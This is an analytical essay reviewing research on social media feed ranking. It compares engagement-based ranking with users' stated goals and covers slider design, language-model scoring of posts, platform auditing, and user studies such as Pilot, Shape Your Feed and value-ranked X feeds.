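People may give answers that flatter themselves when asked what they want to see. Someone who wants to seem serious, even to herself, will ask for more science and less gossip. She may also sincerely want to be a person who reads about science but never open an article on it. A feed based on her stated wishes would fill up with posts she scrolls past, and she might reasonably complain that it was dull. Behaviour is a useful check because a wish she never acts on, even when she easily could, may be more of an aspiration than a preference.

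Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that satisfaction answers correlate strongly with behaviour but are "extremely sparse", which makes it hard to train a model on them. Bakhshi and colleagues gave extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom responded, based on characteristics such as age, region and activity. Weighting can't correct for differences that the company doesn't record, such as how much someone likes to complain.

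Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. Cunningham and colleagues report that people respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and that on a five-point scale they rarely choose anything below 4. According to the workshop paper, a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company that chooses its questions this way can present its own judgement as its users' stated preference, which is harder to challenge than open paternalism.

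Finally, Cunningham (2023) notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that people with feeds ranked by engagement consistently return more, over long periods, than people with unranked feeds. In the 2020 experiment that Facebook's emergency measures complicated, the chronological feed reduced time spent on Facebook by 20 per cent, and a similar feed reduced time spent on Instagram by 10 per cent. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so frequent return visits should indicate considered approval.

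That inference has three weaknesses. Many of the students in the TikTok study kept using the app because everyone else was on it, even though they would have paid to see it disappear. Opening an app can also be as thoughtless as scrolling, especially after a notification. And the experiments show that people use an engagement-ranked feed more than a newest-first one, but not that they would use it more than a feed sorted by what they say they want.

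### Behaviour that the feed has produced

What people do on a feed depends on what the company has put in front of them, so their behaviour is a less neutral guide to what they want than it would be if the company only recorded settled preferences. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to do so, but 35 per cent left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default. Someone who inferred preferences from behaviour alone would conclude that either almost nobody or about a third of users wanted the numbers hidden, depending on the default.

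A feed can also change what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, argues that choosing a recommender implicitly means choosing how to shift its users' preferences. The problem is most serious for systems trained to maximise long-term engagement, because they can increase it by making users easier to satisfy.

Suppose a user sees 100 posts a week and clicks on 30 per cent of gardening posts and 20 per cent of angry political posts. A feed of gardening posts would get 300 clicks in ten weeks. Now suppose that four weeks of angry political posts would give her a taste for them and raise her click rate on them to 50 per cent. A feed of those posts would get 80 clicks in the first four weeks and 300 in the next six, for a total of 380. A system that maximises clicks over ten weeks will therefore show her the political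 posts, though nobody designed it to change her. Anyone who then looked at her recent behaviour would conclude that she prefers politics to gardening and that the feed is giving her what she wants.

A short-sighted system wouldn't make this investment, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it can still cause undesirable shifts in preferences. If it shows her a few angry posts for some other reason and she starts to click on them, it will show her more. The researchers propose using past data to predict how a new system would change people's preferences, and keeping the system within limits its designers believe are safe.

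But somebody has to set those limits. A feed can lead a user to enjoy opera or to enjoy quarrels. Both change her preferences, and her clicks can't show which change is unwelcome. The designers could ask her which changes she would welcome, but beforehand she may not know what she is missing, and afterwards she might approve of a change only because it has happened to her.

### A trial that could settle more of it

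Most of the evidence so far comes from ratings of single posts or from trials lasting a few weeks. A better test would have people use different kinds of feed for longer and then judge them. Half the participants could get a feed based on behaviour for six months and then one based on stated preferences, while the other half got the same feeds in the opposite order. Both feeds would draw on the same posts, and nobody would know which was which. Another group could set their own ranking weights, as people have done in some smaller experiments.

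At the end, participants would choose which feed to keep and say how much they would pay to keep it, with a real chance of having to pay. If most chose the feed based on stated preferences, regardless of which feed they had used first, companies would have little excuse for relying so heavily on clicks. If most chose the feed based on behaviour, those who distrust ranking by engagement would have to accept that people endorse it on reflection. If people mostly chose whichever feed they had used last, that would suggest that feeds shape the preferences people use to judge them.

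Such a trial would have to be large, because Cunningham and colleagues report that even major changes to ranking usually move broad measures, such as well-being, by less than 0.05 SD. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 6,300 people per feed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD. Six months may also be too short, since Facebook's result reversed only some time between one month and two years. The company would also have to record every other change to its ranking, to avoid a repeat of the dispute over the 2020 experiment.

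*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that sends people news recommendations and a short survey every week. Because users stay on the platform, researchers can study how their opinions of a recommender develop, though a newsletter is much easier to stop using than TikTok.

Someone who trusts behaviour more than statements might object that the trial still treats statements as decisive, because it ends by asking people what they think. The payments partly address this objection, and researchers could address it further by recording how often people used their chosen feed over the following year. If someone paid for the calmer feed and then hardly opened it, she might have lost interest, or she might have wanted a feed she could easily put down, and the researchers would have to ask her which.

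## Turning a stated goal into a ranking

A user who wants a calmer feed has to express that goal, and the software has to turn it into a score for each post and combine that score with any others it uses. She then needs to see what changed so that she can correct any mistakes. Any of these steps can fail, so the feed may not do what she asked even if she was clear and the company tried to follow her request.

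### Four ways to ask

A platform can give users sliders, have them choose between pairs of posts, let them point to examples, or let them write instructions in ordinary language.

| Method | Effort | Precision | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders | Low for one or two, higher for many | Exact numbers, but few people know which number they mean | The same number has different effects in different designs |
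| Pairwise choices | Each is quick, but a full picture needs many | Good at revealing trade-offs | The system credits the choice to the wrong difference between the posts |
| Example posts | Very low | Poor from one example, better from many | The system picks the wrong reason for the reaction |
| Written instructions | Low to start, higher to refine | Can include conditions and exceptions | The system takes a vague word too literally or fills in the gaps itself |

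People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences. In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) point out that anyone can say they prefer more holiday to less, but can't say that they like 30 days 2.5 times as much as 28. They asked 32 people to express their holiday preferences in eight ways. Participants found it easy to rate or order single features, such as the location, and liked doing so fairly well. They liked ordering 27 complete holidays least, and it also took the most effort.

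Pairwise choices avoid numbers but can take a long time. Comparing every pair among 19 goals would take 171 choices, though a well-designed program could skip many. Pommeranz and colleagues also cite research in which people were less willing to accept a decision tool that made them state trade-offs, although its advice was not necessarily worse.

Examples and instructions fail in other ways. When Goyal and colleagues tested Pilot, their tool for designing Bluesky feeds, one participant rejected some posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system recorded that they disliked art and design. Another asked for academic papers and got a rule that searched for the word "academic".

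*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared labelling examples, writing rules and instructing a language model as ways to build personal moderation filters. The 37 participants were not programmers. Instructions worked best, but participants preferred to start with different methods in different situations and had trouble refining all three kinds of filter. Some put example posts into their instructions or wrote instructions that looked like rules. A platform that offers only one method will therefore make the task harder than necessary.

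Separate sliders also can't express preferences that depend on each other. Suppose a user enjoys sarcasm in comedy but hates it in news. If the system adds a fixed number of points for sarcasm, that number must be positive to rank sarcastic comedy above plain comedy and negative to rank sarcastic news below plain news, so no single number works for both. A written instruction can state this condition directly. Such preferences may be common, since 34 per cent of participants in the holiday study had favourite and least favourite holidays that shared a feature.

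### How language models score posts

Clicks don't measure whether a post is calm or kind, so recent systems use language models to read the posts. These systems use the models for quite different tasks.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a system that re-ranks X by 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and achievement. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each post on every value from 0 to 6, using the post's text, images and links, definitions of the values and two worked examples. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the program calculates a weighted sum, as platforms do for engagement, but with scores for what a post expresses instead of what the user will do with it. If she sets tradition to 1 and personal security to 0.25, a post has to express security four times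 as strongly as another post expresses tradition to rank level with it.

The scale doesn't distinguish posts that oppose a value from posts that have nothing to do with it, because both score 0. A user who turns up tolerance will see tolerant posts first, but an intolerant rant and a soup recipe will both get 0 for tolerance.

In Pilot, a language model gives each post up to five topic tags and turns a user's written request into at most eight proposed rules, which take effect only if the user accepts them. A fixed formula, not the language model, scores and orders the posts. A post can match a rule by meaning as well as by exact wording, but Goyal and colleagues require a closer match to hide a post than to promote one. Users won't notice that a good post has been hidden, but they can see an irrelevant post and correct the rule that promoted it.

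Shape Your Feed, the conversational system that Xu and colleagues built at Meta, puts the model's judgement straight into the ranking. It keeps a written profile of what the user has said she likes and dislikes. The model compares this profile with a whole list of posts at once, giving positive scores to posts that match her likes and negative scores to posts that match her dislikes. The system drops posts below a cut-off and ranks the rest by this formula:

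final score = α × match with profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

α is a number between 0 and 1. The user can change her profile, but α belongs to the system's own settings.

### Error and cost

Language models seem to label posts about as reliably as people do. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested their model on 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people. The model's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points on the seven-point scale, while a single person's differed by 1.07. With errors of this size, a post scored 4 and a post scored 5 could easily belong in the opposite order.

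Meta's model is worse at finding matching posts than its 95.8 per cent accuracy suggests. The test used 1,029 examples that people had labelled, and the other percentages that Xu and colleagues report imply that only 87 of them matched the user's profile. A model that always answered "no match" would therefore have been 91.5 per cent accurate. Meta's model found 65 of the 87 and wrongly flagged 21 others, so it missed a quarter of the matching posts, and about a quarter of the posts it flagged were mistakes.

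Both teams used models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors. But a feed has to load quickly. Meta's model has 8 billion parameters and takes about a third of a second to score a list. Xu and colleagues rejected a version with 70 billion because it was too slow and needed too much memory.

The cost also depends on what the model has to assess. A topic tag or a value score describes only the post, so a platform can compute it once and use it for every reader. A match with a personal profile needs a separate assessment for each reader. If a million people each have 300 candidate posts, that is 300 million assessments. Platforms can save money by training a small model on a large model's answers. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for RecBot, a shopping recommender that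 follows written commands. Even so, preset goals are much cheaper to run than personal ones, which gives companies a reason to offer users a short menu of preset goals.

### A slider set to 60 per cent

Suppose a slider sets how much quality counts in the ranking, and predicted engagement makes up the rest. Item X has a quality score of 0.55 and an engagement score of 0.30. Item Y has 0.45 and 0.60. If q is the weight on quality, X ranks first when

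0.55q + 0.30(1 − q) > 0.45q + 0.60(1 − q)

X leads by 0.10 on quality and trails by 0.30 on engagement. For X to rank higher, quality has to count more than three times as much as engagement, so its weight must be above 75 per cent.

Now suppose the engineers first standardise the scores by subtracting each measure's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Quality has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and engagement has an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15. X is one standard deviation above average on quality and one below on engagement, while Y is the reverse. Any weight on quality above 50 per cent now puts X first.

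| | Raw score with the slider at 60% | Standardised score with the slider at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Item X | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Item Y | 0.51 | −0.20 |

Moving the slider from 50 to 60 per cent therefore leaves the order of these two items unchanged in the first design but puts X on top in the second. The slider in the first design does work, but quality scores vary so little that moving it through most of its range has no visible effect, and a user might reasonably conclude that it was fake.

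Standardising creates a smaller problem, because the standard deviation depends on which posts are in the pool. If a batch of terrible posts doubles the standard deviation of quality to 0.10, the slider has to pass 67 per cent before X ranks first. A setting of 60 per cent would no longer put X first, even though neither the user nor the company had changed anything. Engineers can largely avoid this by standardising against a fixed sample, such as last month's posts.

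Pilot has a similar difficulty with time. Its formula for a post's priority is

priority = W − g × ln(2 + age in hours)

W is the total weight of the rules that the post matches, and g sets how much freshness matters. The user can set g to 2.8 ("Fresh first"), 1.8 ("Balanced") or 0.5 ("Timeless"), and this choice affects how much difference her subject weights make. Suppose a 22-hour-old post is on a subject she has given a weight of +3, and a one-hour-old post matches no rule. On "Balanced" the older post scores −2.7 and the newer one −2.0, so the newer post ranks higher. On "Timeless" the older post ranks higher, with 1.4 against −0.5.

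One remedy is to let her watch the feed change as she moves the slider, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did. Another is to show her X and Y and ask which she would rather see first. If she picks X, the software can infer a weight above 75 per cent in the raw design or above 50 per cent in the standardised one, so she doesn't need to know which design it uses.

### Goals that overlap

A slider also achieves little if the goals at its two ends favour the same posts. If quality and engagement have a correlation of 0.8, the feed already resembles a quality ranking when the slider is at zero. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) cites work in which goals sometimes agreed in this way, as making a playlist more musically coherent also made its recommendations more accurate in some cases. A company could offer twenty sliders for closely correlated goals and still give users almost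 no control over the feed.

When a user sets several sliders, values that overlap are double-counted. A post about volunteers feeding refugees might score 5 for caring and 5 for equality. With both sliders at 1, it gets 10 points, whereas a post that expresses tradition as strongly as possible gets 6 with that slider at 1. The user meant to treat the three values equally but has made kindness count about twice. If she leaves caring at 1 but sets equality to −1 because she is tired of slogans, the post about volunteers gets 0 points.

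Schwartz's theory helps predict these effects. It arranges values in a circle, with those that have similar motives next to each other and those that have conflicting motives on opposite sides. An interface could warn a user who gives more weight to two neighbouring values that posts expressing both will count twice. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their interface hid some conflicts by letting people set every value independently.

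### Minimums and strict priorities

In a weighted sum, a high score on one goal can make up for a low score on another. On the raw scores, with the slider at 60 per cent, an item with a quality of 0.10 and an engagement score of 0.99 gets 0.456 and ranks above X. A user who finds this unacceptable needs a minimum quality score, not a bigger weight. If she sets the minimum at 0.50, both that item and Y drop out of her feed.

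Minimums are crude, however. A minimum quality of 0.5 excludes a post that scores 0.499, and several minimums together can leave a feed empty. Jannach describes systems that automatically relax some of a user's conditions when nothing meets them all. That is sensible if the system notifies her, but otherwise it will look like a failure to follow her instructions.

A stricter rule, lexicographic ordering, ranks everything by the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. In an example from Pommeranz and colleagues, a buyer who cares most about a garage will rank any house with one above every house without one, however good the garden. The rule works for attributes a house either has or lacks, but works badly for finely graded scores. A post with a quality of 0.551 would always rank above one with 0.550, so the second goal would hardly ever matter. Sorting quality into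 a few broad bands would create more ties for the second goal to break.

Many requests mix firm limits with mild preferences, so a system needs to tell them apart. RecBot uses a limit such as "under $50" to filter items, and a liking for romantic films to raise some scores. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, found that they needed the same separation even when a language model did the scoring. When they asked the model for one overall rating, it gave high ratings to posts on subjects the user had excluded, because those posts met the user's other criteria. The model was trading criteria off against each other as a weighted sum does, with weights that nobody had chosen. They now filter posts for relevance first and rate only the ones that pass.

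### Posts that never reach the ranking

These methods can only rank posts that are already in the pool, so they are much better at removing unwanted posts than at finding wanted ones. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected up to about 270 posts at a time from a participant's For You feed on X and showed the top 20. If only three of the 270 are about her town, changing the weights can't add a fourth. X had also already selected those posts largely for engagement, so a user who asks for humility will get the posts that show the most humility among those X expected her to engage with.

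Pilot partly avoids this by letting users choose their sources. In the comparison of its controls, it drew up to 2,000 posts from at most five sources, with no more than 600 from any one. Meta can go further because it owns the whole stock of posts. When a user states a new interest, Shape Your Feed searches for posts about it and adds to her pool the ones that a lightweight model predicts she is most likely to engage with. Someone who asks for gardening may therefore get arguments about weedkiller, if those are the gardening posts she is most likely to react to.

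An outside developer can't search a platform's stock of posts unless the platform allows it. A law that let third parties re-rank feeds, but not influence which posts they receive to rank, would therefore give users much less control than it seemed to.

### Vague requests

People often don't know exactly what they want, a problem Popowski and colleagues call the articulation gap. For example, someone might ask for "funny posts" without having considered how much sarcasm they can stand. In their system, a language model interviews users about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. Users also say how important each preference is. One person began by asking for unbiased, reliable and well-sourced news. After the interview, the system had a detailed scoring guide that gave the highest marks to items such as short factual updates on American politics with a link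 to a reputable source, lower marks if the link was missing, and zero for rumours presented as fact.

Some users can't state a goal because they know only that they are bored. Xie and Qi (2026) designed RED-REC for these users in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*. After a user scrolls through about 20 posts, the system offers to describe her feed, which might be three-quarters food and fashion. It then suggests three or four directions she can click on, asks at most one follow-up question, and replaces only 20 to 30 per cent of the posts at each refresh so that the change isn't jarring.

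Both systems help people form a goal as well as report one. Pommeranz and colleagues review evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, so the wording of the questions matters, as it does in surveys. If a company's interviewer suggests four topics that all attract advertisers, the user may pick one and sincerely believe the choice was her own. She should at least be able to read the finished scoring guide and change it. Popowski and colleagues let people make corrections at the end of the interview.

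### Passing wishes and old settings

A new request may contradict an old one. RecBot keeps the stored preferences if the user seems satisfied, adds a new preference if it is compatible with them, and replaces an old one if the user says something like "instead of" or "no longer interested in". Shape Your Feed also removes contradictory records from its profile.

Replacing an old preference with a new one works better for shopping than for feeds. Someone who has switched from Windows laptops to Macs probably doesn't want to see both, but a user whose standing goal is less politics may ask for the results on election night. If the system deletes the older preference, she will get politics for weeks. It should record the request as an exception that ends the next morning, and ask whether she wants to extend it. The system should also be careful about turning a complaint into a permanent rule,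 since a single irritating post may have prompted it. Tang and colleagues report that 57 per cent of the commands on their platform were negative.

Settings also go out of date. Goyal and colleagues suggest storing each preference with its age, scope and observed effect, and having temporary ones expire. But expiry can also be an undisclosed change. Meta's system stores what users tell it for only a limited period, and Xu and colleagues don't say how long. If a request for less politics lapses without notice, the user will see politics return and won't know whether her setting expired or the company overruled it. A reminder a few days beforehand would prevent this.

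### Creators who write for the score

When a ranking depends on a language model's reading of a post, the creator controls almost everything the model reads, whereas a ranking based on likes or replies requires the creator to get other people to act. For example, someone selling useless supplements can open with a line about caring for one's family, and a rumour account can add a link to a respectable newspaper. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that their method ignores who wrote a post, so a charity and a swindler would get the same score for the same words. Considering the account's record would help, as would having people check a sample of the highest-scoring posts.

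Personal goals offer some protection, since no creator can satisfy thousands of different instructions at once. But if most people choose from five presets, creators will have only five sets of instructions to satisfy. In that case, the platform could publish what it means by "quality" but keep the exact instructions to the model private, as it might reasonably hide the cut-offs it uses to catch spam.

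### Checking that the platform obeys

A user can start with a blind test. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed people two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by their chosen values, and asked which was which. Someone who is guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four in a row right. If a user can't tell the versions apart, the control has no effect she can notice. Telling them apart shows only that the control worked in the test, and a company could make the difference larger there than in her everyday feed.

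She can also count posts in her ordinary feed, if she counts enough of them. Suppose a fifth of them are political and a setting is supposed to halve that share. In a sample of 20 posts, she would expect the number of political posts to fall from four to two. But even if the setting did nothing, she would see two or fewer about one time in five. In a sample of 200, a fall from 40 to 20 would almost never happen by chance. A quiet week for news could still cause such a fall, so the fairest test is to rank the same posts at the same moment with the setting on and off. A platform could provide a button for this. If it refused, researchers could recruit volunteers and decide at random who turns the setting on.

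Pilot is the easiest of the three systems to check. The same posts, rules and time always produce the same order. For every post, the program records which rules the post matched, how many points each rule contributed and the final score, so anyone who has the record can redo the sums. The program also draws its explanations from that record.

Shape Your Feed attaches a sentence to some posts, such as "Because you asked for more" of a topic. The sentence may be true, but it doesn't show the user how much her request counted. Suppose one post scores 0.9 for matching her profile and 0.1 for engagement, and another scores 0.1 and 0.3. The first ranks higher only if α is above 0.2. If Meta cut α from 0.3 to 0.1, the second would overtake it, while her profile and the explanations stayed the same. Meta would have changed the goal of her feed, so a change to α needs a notice as much as a change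 to the weight on comments does.

Goyal and colleagues propose a measure called memory edit fidelity for systems that remember what users want. It measures whether changing a visible preference reliably changes later rankings. An auditor could add a false interest, such as falconry, to some test accounts, delete it a week later and check whether falconry posts stop appearing. The auditor should not use the accounts to click on anything in the meantime, because otherwise the platform could say that it had learned the interest from the accounts' behaviour.

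## What happens when people set their own ranking goals

Even if a platform faithfully turns a user's stated goal into a ranking, she may not like the feed or may ignore the posts she asked for. Researchers have tested this by letting people set weights, pick values or choose between algorithms. Only two of the experiments described here used real social media posts. The others used films, news articles or lotteries, so they are weaker evidence about feeds.

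### Can people use the controls, and do they like the result?

In an early test, Harper and colleagues let users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers, adjust how popular and how recent their recommended films were (*Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, 2015). Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska report in *Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* that users rated the adjusted recommendations more highly but disliked the controls, two buttons labelled only "left" and "right". Users did not settle on the same setting, and no single setting worked equally well for everybody, so any default a company chooses for all its users will suit some of them badly.

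It is harder to see which values a post expresses than to check a film's age. In 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their own values. They ran two pre-registered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. Each trial was the blind test described earlier, in which a participant tried to tell the value-ranked version of her own X feed from X's version.

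In the first experiment, 141 Americans saw feeds ranked by a single value that they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They correctly identified the re-ranked feed 76 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was highest, at about 90 per cent, for values such as caring and equality. It was only 62 per cent for independence of action, perhaps because X's ranking already favours posts of that kind and re-ranking for it changes less.

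In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. The researchers limited some people to adjusting one, two, three, four or five of the 19 values and let the others adjust all of them. People who changed one slider recognised their feed in 72.6 per cent of trials, and people who changed more than one did so in 61.5 per cent.

The difference is larger than it looks, because some of the right answers were guesses. If a user recognises her feed in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, she will be right in k + (1 − k)/2 of them. A score of 72.6 per cent then implies that k is about 45 per cent, and a score of 61.5 per cent implies about 23 per cent. Changing a second slider therefore roughly halved people's ability to recognise the resulting feed. Changing more than two made little further difference.

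The comparison between one slider and several is less reliable than the rest of the study. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues made it only after looking for a steady decline with each extra slider and finding no significant one. Participants also decided how many sliders to change within their limit, so those who changed only one may have differed from the rest to begin with. Still, people can probably handle one value at a time fairly well and several at once only a little better than chance. Participants did not find it significantly more work to set several sliders. This is a problem because a user may set ten without noticing that she can no longer tell what they do.

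The researchers also didn't ask people which version they would rather read. Someone might correctly identify the feed full of caring posts and still prefer the one X gave her. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for getting all four answers right, so they were probably looking much harder than people do when they scroll.

Goyal and colleagues report more about what people enjoyed, but they studied very few people. All seven people who tried the first version of Pilot said they felt more in control than on the platforms they normally used. In a later comparison of three versions, ten people used a simple version first, then a middle version and a full version in varying order. One person agreed that the controls got in the way of reading in the simple version, compared with three in the middle version and five in the full version.

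Which version people preferred depended partly on the order in which they tried them. Three of the five people who tried the middle version before the full one preferred the middle version, while four of the five who tried the full version first preferred the full one. Most of those four named a feature they missed when it was gone. Goyal and colleagues suspect that people dislike losing a control more than they value gaining it. If so, asking people whether they want to keep a control will make it seem more useful than it is.

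Six of the ten participants also noticed that their feed had moved in the right direction but too far. One marked a handful of food posts as preferred and then got little else. Numeric weights made this worse for some people, because they didn't know what number to enter. Two chose theirs more or less at random, and one of them objected that the system "leaves the burden on my calibration". But another participant missed the weights more than anything else, because pressing a plus button was easier than thinking of the right word.

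Six of the ten participants also wanted more variety, more balance or to regularly see things that were new to them. None of the versions let them ask for this directly, because each control acted on a kind of post and variety is a property of the whole feed. One participant wanted about 10 per cent of the feed to be chosen without regard to their instructions.

Five people said that managing a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one. One would "just close my tab and open Reddit" if it began to feel like work. Four said their effort would depend on the stakes, and one of them would put a lot of effort into managing a feed of research papers but very little into one about travel or food. Seven expected to press the buttons on individual posts constantly while reading but to open the list of stored preferences only every week or two. Participants made these predictions at the end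 of a session of about 75 minutes, and people are often wrong about how diligent they will be.

### Do people choose what they asked for?

*Looks Can Be Deceiving* (Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto, 2023) reports a film experiment in which people could ask for variety, which Pilot's users couldn't do. The 106 people who completed it first picked films they had seen and liked. In each of eight rounds, they then saw two lists of recommendations side by side. One contained the films the system predicted they would like best. The other combined predicted liking with novelty and diversity, using weights participants could change after every round. Participants ticked the films they would consider watching that night and gave each list up to five stars.

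The researchers tried two ways of building the combined list. One scored each film by a weighted average of the three goals. The other aimed to give each goal a share of the list proportional to its weight.

| How the system built the list | Share of films ticked | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted liking only | 37% | 3.20 |
| Declared goals, in proportion | 26% | 2.68 |
| Declared goals, weighted average | 19% | 2.34 |

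People clearly preferred the lists that ignored their declared weights. Those who had asked for the most diversity were the least satisfied with the lists designed to provide it. They gave those lists an average of 2.64 stars, compared with 2.84 from those who had asked for less. Even so, they did not ask for less diversity in later rounds. Dokoupil and colleagues conclude that users seem to have overstated their taste for diversity.

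There are other explanations. The system counted two films as diverse if different people had rated them highly. Nobody can see that from a poster and a plot summary, and users who asked for diversity may have been thinking of genres or countries. The question about tonight also favours safe choices. A user can want variety in the options and still pick something familiar, just as a diner may want a long menu and still order her usual dish.

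The result doesn't support ranking by engagement either, because the winning list was based on films that people had rated four stars or more, films participants said they had liked, and films they said they would consider watching. It relied on what people said about particular films, while the losing lists relied partly on what they said about abstract qualities. People seem to be better at judging examples than at assigning weights to words like "novelty".

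There is some evidence that the combined lists benefited people later. Participants who took an above-average share of their films from these lists in the first two rounds gave later recommendations an average of 2.92 stars, against 2.61 for everyone else, though both groups ticked about the same number of films. This resembles the long tests at Facebook and YouTube in which quality measures first reduced activity and later increased it. But participants chose which lists to take films from, and people who enjoy unfamiliar films may simply give higher ratings when they are recommended more of them. Eight rounds in one sitting are also weak evidence about the effects of months of use.

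Dokoupil and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 121 participants to test whether a better control would close the gap. One group set their weights with ordinary sliders, another chose options such as "slightly more" or "less" than last time, and a third distributed virtual coins among the goals. Over six rounds, participants again ticked more films from the lists based on predicted liking (3,096) than from the other lists (2,200).

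The coin users gave predicted liking an average weight of 42 per cent, while the slider users gave it 51 per cent. The groups asked for noticeably different lists, apparently because they had different controls. A company that wanted to show that its users favoured a particular goal could therefore push the result towards that goal through its choice of control. The coin users also ticked the fewest films from the lists they had ordered.

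A fourth group had sliders that looked ordinary but did not apply the weights users chose. People in the earlier experiment had seemed to ask for too much novelty and diversity, so the researchers raised the weight on predicted liking by half without telling users, then rescaled all three weights to add up to 100 per cent. Someone who set predicted liking to 50 per cent and the other two weights to 25 per cent each would get 60 per cent predicted liking (75/125).

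This was an undisclosed change to goals that people had set for themselves, based on the theory that they didn't know what they would enjoy. It brought little measurable benefit. The group with altered sliders gave slightly higher ratings than the group with unaltered ones (2.95 against 2.74) and ticked a slightly smaller share of films, but neither difference was significant. People with unaltered sliders agreed more strongly that the recommendations matched their interests. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, its results don't support a company secretly correcting users' settings because it thinks it knows better.

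Most users would find it easier to choose a ready-made algorithm than to set weights. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can tell which algorithm serves them better. The 284 participants first revealed how much risk they liked. They then chose repeatedly from lists of ten lotteries with prizes of up to $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries only by the participant's taste for risk. The other also favoured lotteries that would cost the organiser less, much as a shop might promote its most profitable products. Participants knew the algorithms only as Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2.

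After ten rounds with each algorithm, participants received a dollar that they could spend to influence which one they got for the last ten rounds. Each algorithm started with a 50 per cent chance, and participants could shift that chance by one percentage point for every two cents they spent. On average they spent 14 cents in favour of the better algorithm, enough to raise its chance to 57 per cent. The amount they spent was almost unrelated to how much the better algorithm had helped them. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

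The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because participants were charged more for the better algorithm than it was worth to them. Spending the whole dollar raised their chance of getting it from 50% to 100%, which made financial sense only if it was worth at least $2 more than the biased one. The biased algorithm cost participants about $0.57 a round, adjusted for their risk preferences, and Schleef paid out on only one round, so the increase in probability was worth about 29 cents. A careful participant would have spent nothing, whether the algorithm had helped her a little or a lot, so one wouldn't expect spending to follow the benefits closely.

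Participants still relied less on the biased ranking, even though they were poor at putting a price on a better one. They picked the top lottery 45 per cent of the time when the better algorithm had ranked the list and 21 per cent of the time when the biased one had. As in the film studies, people were better at judging the options in front of them than at answering an abstract question about the system. A platform could make that question easier by telling users what each algorithm is for, which Schleef deliberately did not do.

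### What people see, and who else it affects

People who can choose their own news may choose only news they agree with. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this with 102 American voters in late 2021, in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* Each participant voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half also had two sliders for each of eleven political topics, such as guns and taxes. One controlled how many articles they got on the topic, and the other controlled how liberal or conservative those articles were on average. These sliders are closer to topic controls than to controls over the ranking objective.

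The researchers measured the variety of political views in the 200 articles that the system ranked highest for each person, before the first article and after the last. On a scale from 0 to 1, variety fell by 0.16 for people who could only vote and by about the same amount, 0.17, for people who also had sliders.

The sliders had more effect on how extreme the articles were. Liu and colleagues scored extremeness from 0 for a centrist source to 2 for a strongly liberal or conservative one, and divided people into thirds by where they started.

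| Articles at the start | Change with voting only | Change with voting and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Middle third | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| Most extreme third | −0.01 | −0.40 |

People with sliders moved further in both directions than the other group. Most moved towards the centre, but those who started with mild articles moved slightly away from it. In each third, the difference between the two groups would be significant if it were the only test, but none is significant at the stricter threshold the researchers used to correct for running several tests. With about 17 people in each cell of the table, the figures are best read as suggestive.

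News can become less extreme and less varied at the same time. Ten articles spread evenly from strongly liberal to strongly conservative score 1 for variety, the maximum, and 1.2 for extremeness. Ten centrist articles score 0 on both. A reader who switches from the first set to the second avoids partisan articles but also sees less of what each side thinks.

The design of the sliders may have prevented them from widening anyone's reading. Each topic had a single slider for political slant, so a user could ask for liberal articles on guns or centrist ones, but not for a mix of liberal and conservative ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which Pilot's users also ran into. An obvious next step would be to test letting users set the range of views as well as the average.

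Readers were also bad at noticing the narrowing. People without sliders agreed that they had seen diverse articles, but many changed their minds when the researchers showed them a chart of those articles' political slant. A platform could show such a chart to everyone, including people who never touch a setting. People who had sliders felt better informed about how recommender systems work but enjoyed the experience less.

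On X, the feeds of the 47 participants who could adjust all 19 value sliders gained much more content about caring for others, equality and tolerance than about wealth, power and status. Many critics of social media would welcome that change. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not measure political variety, so these feeds may also have been politically narrower. Ranking by users' stated preferences did narrow feeds in the Twitter audit described earlier, where tweets from users' political opponents largely disappeared.

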